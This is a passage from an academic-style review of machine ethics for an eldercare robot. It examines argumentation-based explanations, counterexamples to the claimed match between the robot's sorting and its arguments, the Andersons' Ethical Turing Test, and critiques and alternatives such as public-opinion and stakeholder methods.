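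The strongest evidence on argument graphs comes from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*. They gave 204 people reasons generated by a language model, either as text or as an interactive map of conclusions, supporting points and objections. The content was the same in both formats. Participants answered 15 questions, saw the model's reasons for each and could then revise their answers. For five questions, the reasons supported a wrong answer.

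On verbal logic puzzles, people who saw the map followed the model's errors 14 percentage points less often and corrected them 13 points more often, but they found the map less satisfying and more demanding than the text. The map helped only on the hard questions. On visual puzzles, it reduced error correction by 23 points, but people liked it better than the text.

The robot's reasoning is closer to the verbal puzzles, so these results give some support to showing people its arguments. They also suggest including the losing arguments. The robot already has arguments for charging, notifying and seeking a task, so this would require no new reasoning. But the puzzles had correct answers that a careful reader could work out, and people less inclined to effortful thinking showed no reliable benefit from the map. A tired or confused patient may not gain much from a diagram of ten arguments.

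Professionals can also find an explanation reasonable without wanting to use it. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) showed eight physicians explanations that filled fixed templates with facts about real patients. The physicians rated the simplest kind most plausible, which listed two features of the case that supported the diagnosis. Most would not have used any of the explanations with a colleague, partly because the templates were the same for every case. The robot's definitions are also templates, and they leave out the features of the case.

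In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) tested explanations of autonomous systems' actions, using written scenarios about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. The analysis covered 104 people, who saw a full explanation, a contrastive one (why this action and not that one), or none. Contrastive explanations produced about half a point more trust than full ones on a five-point scale. Neither produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who saw full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw none.

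The robot's explanation of a rejected action is already contrastive, since it compares two actions and cites the clause that decides between them. It could answer "why did you warn me?" better than the formal explanation for warning does. But Winikoff suggests that a contrastive explanation can fail if it addresses an alternative the listener never had in mind, such as tossing a pancake when she expected it to be flipped with a spatula. A patient who wonders why the robot didn't remind her again will not learn much from hearing why it didn't charge its battery.

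## What the justification proves and what it takes for granted

In the medication example, the robot's sorting routine and its arguments both select warning. Liao and colleagues set out to prove that the two methods always select the same action. The robot acts on the sorting, so if the arguments could select a different action, they would not be the reasons for what the robot does.

### The two propositions

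An action is a *solution* if some ordering of the actions under the principle puts it first. The medication example has one ordering (warn, notify, seek task, charge, engage, remind), so warning is the only solution. Ties allow several orderings and therefore several solutions.

Proposition 2 states that if there is exactly one solution, there is exactly one complete extension, which is also the grounded one. Proposition 3 states that an action is a solution if and only if it is credulously justified, and that a single solution is skeptically justified. (For this to work, "credulously justified" has to mean "in at least one extension," without the paper's usual "but not all.")

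The proof of Proposition 2 starts from the claim that a single solution ranks strictly above every other action, meaning that for each other action, some clause ranks the solution higher and no clause ranks it lower. No argument then attacks the arguments that assume the solution's consequences, and these attack all the others, so they make up the only complete extension.

For Proposition 3, suppose first that an action is a solution. Any attack on its argument comes from an action that ranks at least as high. But the solution came first in the ordering, so it also ranks at least as high as the attacker and can attack back, which means its arguments defend themselves. Now suppose that an action's argument belongs to an admissible set. Liao and colleagues reason that no other action can rank strictly above it, because its argument could not counter the attack. Some ordering therefore puts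 it first.

The result is meant to hold for all four kinds of extension, but it fails for the grounded one whenever actions tie. In the low-battery example, charging and seeking a task are both solutions, and the grounded extension is empty.

The proofs also require the principle to be complete, meaning that it can compare any two actions, and transitive, which the two-clause principle for the car was not. Anderson and Anderson described principles as sorting actions into groups of equal rank, which would provide both properties, but the robot's ten clauses don't guarantee either. The examples below apply those clauses to invented duty vectors and are not discussed by Liao and colleagues.

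### Three actions in a circle

| | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Non-interaction | Autonomy | Immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| a minus b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| b minus c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| c minus a | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Clause u10 ranks a above b and b above c, because it allows a one-degree loss on immobility in return for a one-degree gain on harm. But the two losses add up, so a is two degrees worse than c on immobility. Clause u1, which sets no limit on harm or autonomy, then applies and ranks c above a.

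None of these rankings holds in reverse. Ranking b above a, or c above b, would mean accepting a loss on harm. Only u1 and u2 allow that, but u1 requires a two-degree gain on immobility and u2 allows no loss of autonomy. Ranking a above c would mean losing two degrees on immobility, and no clause allows a loss of more than one degree.

The three actions now form a cycle, with the consequences of each giving a reason to reject those of the next. Each argument attacks the only argument that could defend it, so the only complete extension is empty and no action is justified. A sorting routine would still return one of the three. In fact, all three are solutions under the paper's definition, because the orderings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b each follow the principle from one action to the next.

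### Two actions the principle cannot compare

Let p = (1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and q = (−1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Action p honors a commitment but does some harm to the patient, and q does the opposite. Neither ranks above the other, because choosing p over q loses two degrees on harm with no gain on immobility, and choosing q over p loses two degrees on commitments, where the clauses allow a loss of at most one.

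If the principle does not rank the two actions, neither attacks the other, so the only extension accepts both. Both are then skeptically justified, although the robot can take only one next action. This differs from a tie, where each action gives a reason against the other. Without a ranking, the principle gives no reason to prefer either action, yet the arguments make both look fully approved.

Adding a third action, m = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), makes the result worse. Clause u7 ranks q strictly above m and m strictly above p. But m does not eliminate p, because m's objection to p assumes m's consequences, and q's objection to m rejects them. So p remains skeptically justified even though a strictly better action was available.

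This comes from Dung's notion of defense. Although refuting a critic's premise answers the criticism in a debate, finding an action better than m does not make p better than m.

A later paper, *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020), redefines a solution as an action that no other action ranks strictly above. The solutions and the justified actions then match again in two of the examples. The circle has neither, and when only p and q are available, both are solutions and both are justified. Once m is also available, q is the only solution, but the arguments still justify p.

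### An action without an argument

The two methods can also disagree in a simpler way. Reminding and engaging had no arguments in the medication example because they satisfied no duty, and Liao and colleagues say that such actions are always less preferable. But suppose the robot can either charge, which satisfies readiness by 1 and violates the duty to minimize harm by 2, or seek a task, which scores zero on every duty. Clause u7 ranks seeking a task strictly above charging, so the sorting routine picks it. Only charging has an argument, so the arguments justify charging.

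This is easy to fix. Restoring the 2018 version's rules for such actions would give seeking a task an argument that defeats charging.

### How much this matters for the robot

Nobody has shown that any of these patterns arises in the eldercare robot's domain, and the decision tree may never produce such vectors. Someone with access to the tree could check this quickly, because ten perceptions and six actions give at most 15,360 pairs to compare. The match holds in the medication example regardless, because warning has an argument and ranks strictly above all five alternatives.

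In an interview Anderson and colleagues published in 2021, the interviewers asked whether a machine could get stuck going back and forth between opposing duties. Michael Anderson answered that if the duties are that closely tied, the machine can choose either action when time runs out. He also quoted "Ethics is what you do when you run out of time," a remark the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made to Susan Anderson.

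A random choice is reasonable between charging and seeking a task, which the principle ranks as equals, but poor between p and q, which are two degrees apart on both commitments and harm. Choosing randomly between p and q would settle a serious conflict that the principle does not cover, and the robot should at least report that it had no ethical basis for its choice.

### Testing the principle against ethicists

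Even a perfect match would show only that two computations give the same result from the same duty vectors and principle. If u7 gives harm prevention the wrong weight, the sorting and the arguments will both be wrong.

In 2014, Anderson and Anderson tried to check some of GenEth's principles with what they called an Ethical Turing Test. Alan Turing had proposed judging machine intelligence by comparing a machine's answers with a person's, and the Andersons similarly compared the system's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. Their test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: medication reminders, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving.

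Five ethicists took the test, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) agreed with the system. All five agreed with the system on 17 of the 28 questions, and a majority agreed with it on the other 11. The most contested domain was treatment refusal, which the Andersons consider less suitable for autonomous machines.

There are two reasons to discount the headline figure. First, one of the five ethicists was the project's own, and agreed with the system every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%. Second, about 60% of the questions came from cases used to train the principles, and GenEth's procedure guarantees that the principles get those cases right. Answers to those questions can show whether other ethicists share the project's judgments, but not how well a principle handles new cases.

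The Andersons expected to improve the result by rewording the questions to bring out the relevant ethical features. This might remove misunderstandings, but it would also steer the ethicists toward the system's own description of each case. The study also needs to test whether that description is adequate.

The eldercare robot's principle was not among the four tested. The medication reminder principle is the most similar of the four, but there is no direct evidence from the test about u7 or the other nine clauses.

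### The case against intuition

Hooker and Kim make the most direct criticism of the Andersons' approach in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. They object to learning a machine's ethical principles from ethicists' intuitions. They agree that machines should follow explicit principles, and they credit the Andersons with doing more than anyone to develop the field.

Hooker and Kim say that an intuition is not an argument. Experiments have found that people's moral intuitions respond to irrelevant features of a situation, and Hooker and Kim think professional ethicists do no better. Their evidence about ethicists is indirect. They acknowledge in a footnote that the review they cite looked at whether ethicists behave consistently with their beliefs and did not study ethicists' intuitions.

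They also object that the method gives no guidance when ethicists disagree. The Andersons would keep machines out of such cases, but a machine may end up in one anyway, where doing nothing is also a choice.

Hooker and Kim's other main objection concerns autonomy. When a patient refuses a medication that would only make her more comfortable, the Andersons score notifying the overseer as +1 on beneficence and −2 on autonomy, score not notifying as −1 and +2, and conclude that the system should not notify. Hooker and Kim deny that notifying violates her autonomy, because on their account an action violates someone's autonomy only if it interferes with that person's plans of action. Her preference that the overseer not find out does not count as a plan. Notifying would interfere if it made her lose privileges that she plans to use, unless she gave informed consent beforehand.

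This view changes the outcome of the medication example. Warning and notifying differ only on autonomy, so if neither interferes with the patient's plans, their vectors are identical. Clause u5 then ranks each above the other, and the robot has no ethical reason to warn the patient before reporting her. Many people would see this as a reason to doubt Hooker and Kim's definition, although that reaction is itself an intuition.

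Hooker and Kim also argue that the Andersons' scores cannot protect an individual against a large group. If a company could benefit 10,000 people by getting an innocent manager sent to prison, they say, the system would have to score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001 to rule this out, whereas −2 would be enough if only one person benefited.

GenEth's principles don't add up scores, so this objection has less force against them than against a system that does. A clause can forbid a serious loss of autonomy whatever the benefit, but four of the robot's ten clauses (u1, u7, u8 and u10) set no effective limit on that loss. Under u7, for example, even a one-degree gain on harm can justify any intrusion on the patient's choices.

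Hooker and Kim would instead derive rules from the requirement that an agent's reasons be consistent. One test is whether the reasons for an action would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. A shoplifter who steals a watch because it is easy to get away with fails the test, since shops would lock up their watches if everyone did this. They say their method needs human judgment only on matters of fact, but a person still has to identify the agent's true reasons and decide what counts as interference, a concept Hooker and Kim leave unanalyzed.

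### How the Andersons respond

Liao and colleagues reply to Hooker and Kim only on transparency. Hooker and Kim say that a machine can explain itself by citing the reasons behind its rule. Liao and colleagues answer that a chain of logical deduction is transparent only to some people, and that arguments may work better.

The Andersons' position on intuition has to come from other exchanges. Michael Anderson said in the 2021 interview that ethics involves expertise like any other academic field, and that most people's judgments are partial and inconsistent. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the Andersons answer a different pair of critics. They repeat that machines should stay out of domains where ethicists lack a consensus. They add that many ethical dilemmas are not matters of life and death, and that an eldercare robot weighs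 minor ones all day.

Staying out of contested domains is good advice for a designer deciding what to build, but it helps less once the robot is in someone's home and meets a case nobody anticipated. The robot could notify the overseer, but that is one of the six actions, and under the robot's own scores, it is the most intrusive.

The Andersons also say in that paper that their approach does not permit inconsistency, because GenEth must resolve contradictions as it learns. GenEth does resolve contradictions between training cases, but the circle of a, b and c shows that a principle without such contradictions can still give inconsistent advice about three actions.

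### Asking the public

Awad and colleagues, who include all three creators of the robot's argumentation system, propose using public opinion to break ties when experts cannot agree. Experts choose the relevant features, members of the public judge dilemmas that combine those features, and a learning program similar to GenEth extracts a principle from the majority's answers.

Awad and colleagues tried this on 16 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. About 1,200 people gave some 15,500 responses. The respondents were mostly male, college-educated and in their twenties or thirties, and Awad and colleagues recommend a nationally representative sample for real use.

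In all 16 dilemmas, the majority spared the people who were crossing legally, so a single clause about legality would fit every judgment. The principle that Awad and colleagues report has two clauses, and both include conditions on the sex and age of the people spared. One requires the preferred action to score at least two degrees better on sparing males. A car that justified its action with this clause would be giving the victims' sex as a reason. A principle can reproduce people's judgments and still misstate their reasons, and this could also be true of a principle that GenEth learns from ethicists.

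Susan Anderson said in the interview that discussions with Edmond Awad had changed her mind about driverless cars. She used to think that machines should not act autonomously where lives are at stake. She now thinks that letting the public decide how cars should behave in such cases might lead people to accept them, which would save lives overall. The benefits of public acceptance are not a reason to think that the majority is right.

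Awad and colleagues also describe argumentation as an unnecessary complication for representing ethical preferences. This is less of a reversal than it seems, since a robot can act on its principle without arguments and needs them only to explain what it did.

### Letting stakeholders argue

Ethicists settle the eldercare robot's principle in advance, and the arguments apply it. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) instead brings moral disagreement into the arguments by representing each stakeholder as a source of norms and arguments.

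In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. Its options are to do nothing, tell the parents, or tell both the parents and the police. The law provides an argument for calling the police. The parents argue that they should handle it themselves, and the manufacturer argues that the house should protect customers' privacy. The teenager argues that medical use would be legal, but an observation that the use is recreational defeats this argument.

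Two preferred extensions remain. One includes the argument for calling the police, and the other includes the parents' and the manufacturer's arguments against it. To choose between them, the system ranks the values behind the arguments, with legality at the top. The house calls the police under one method of comparing sets of values, but a second method ranks neither extension above the other.

The arguments are useful here because they rule out the teenager's claim and show exactly where the others disagree. But whether the police come depends on the ranking of values, which the design takes as given. The agent overrules parents who don't accept that legality comes first, without reaching an agreement with them. The eldercare robot at least learns its priorities from judgments that someone could inspect and dispute.

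In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner reviewed 57 articles on systems that use values to justify actions. The most common unresolved problem was complexity. Comparing many outcomes against many values may take too long for a machine that has to act in real time. The next most common was generalizability, because researchers often build a system for one application or leave realistic tests to future work.

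Comparing the eldercare robot's six actions in both directions under ten clauses and seven duties takes at most 2,100 checks, so complexity is not a serious problem. Generalizability is, because Liao and colleagues demonstrate their method on a few worked situations from one domain. Morgan and Wyner suggest that researchers build realistic dilemmas and data for comparing methods. For the robot, these would need to include situations with three or more serious options, since comparing actions only in pairs would never reveal a circular ranking.
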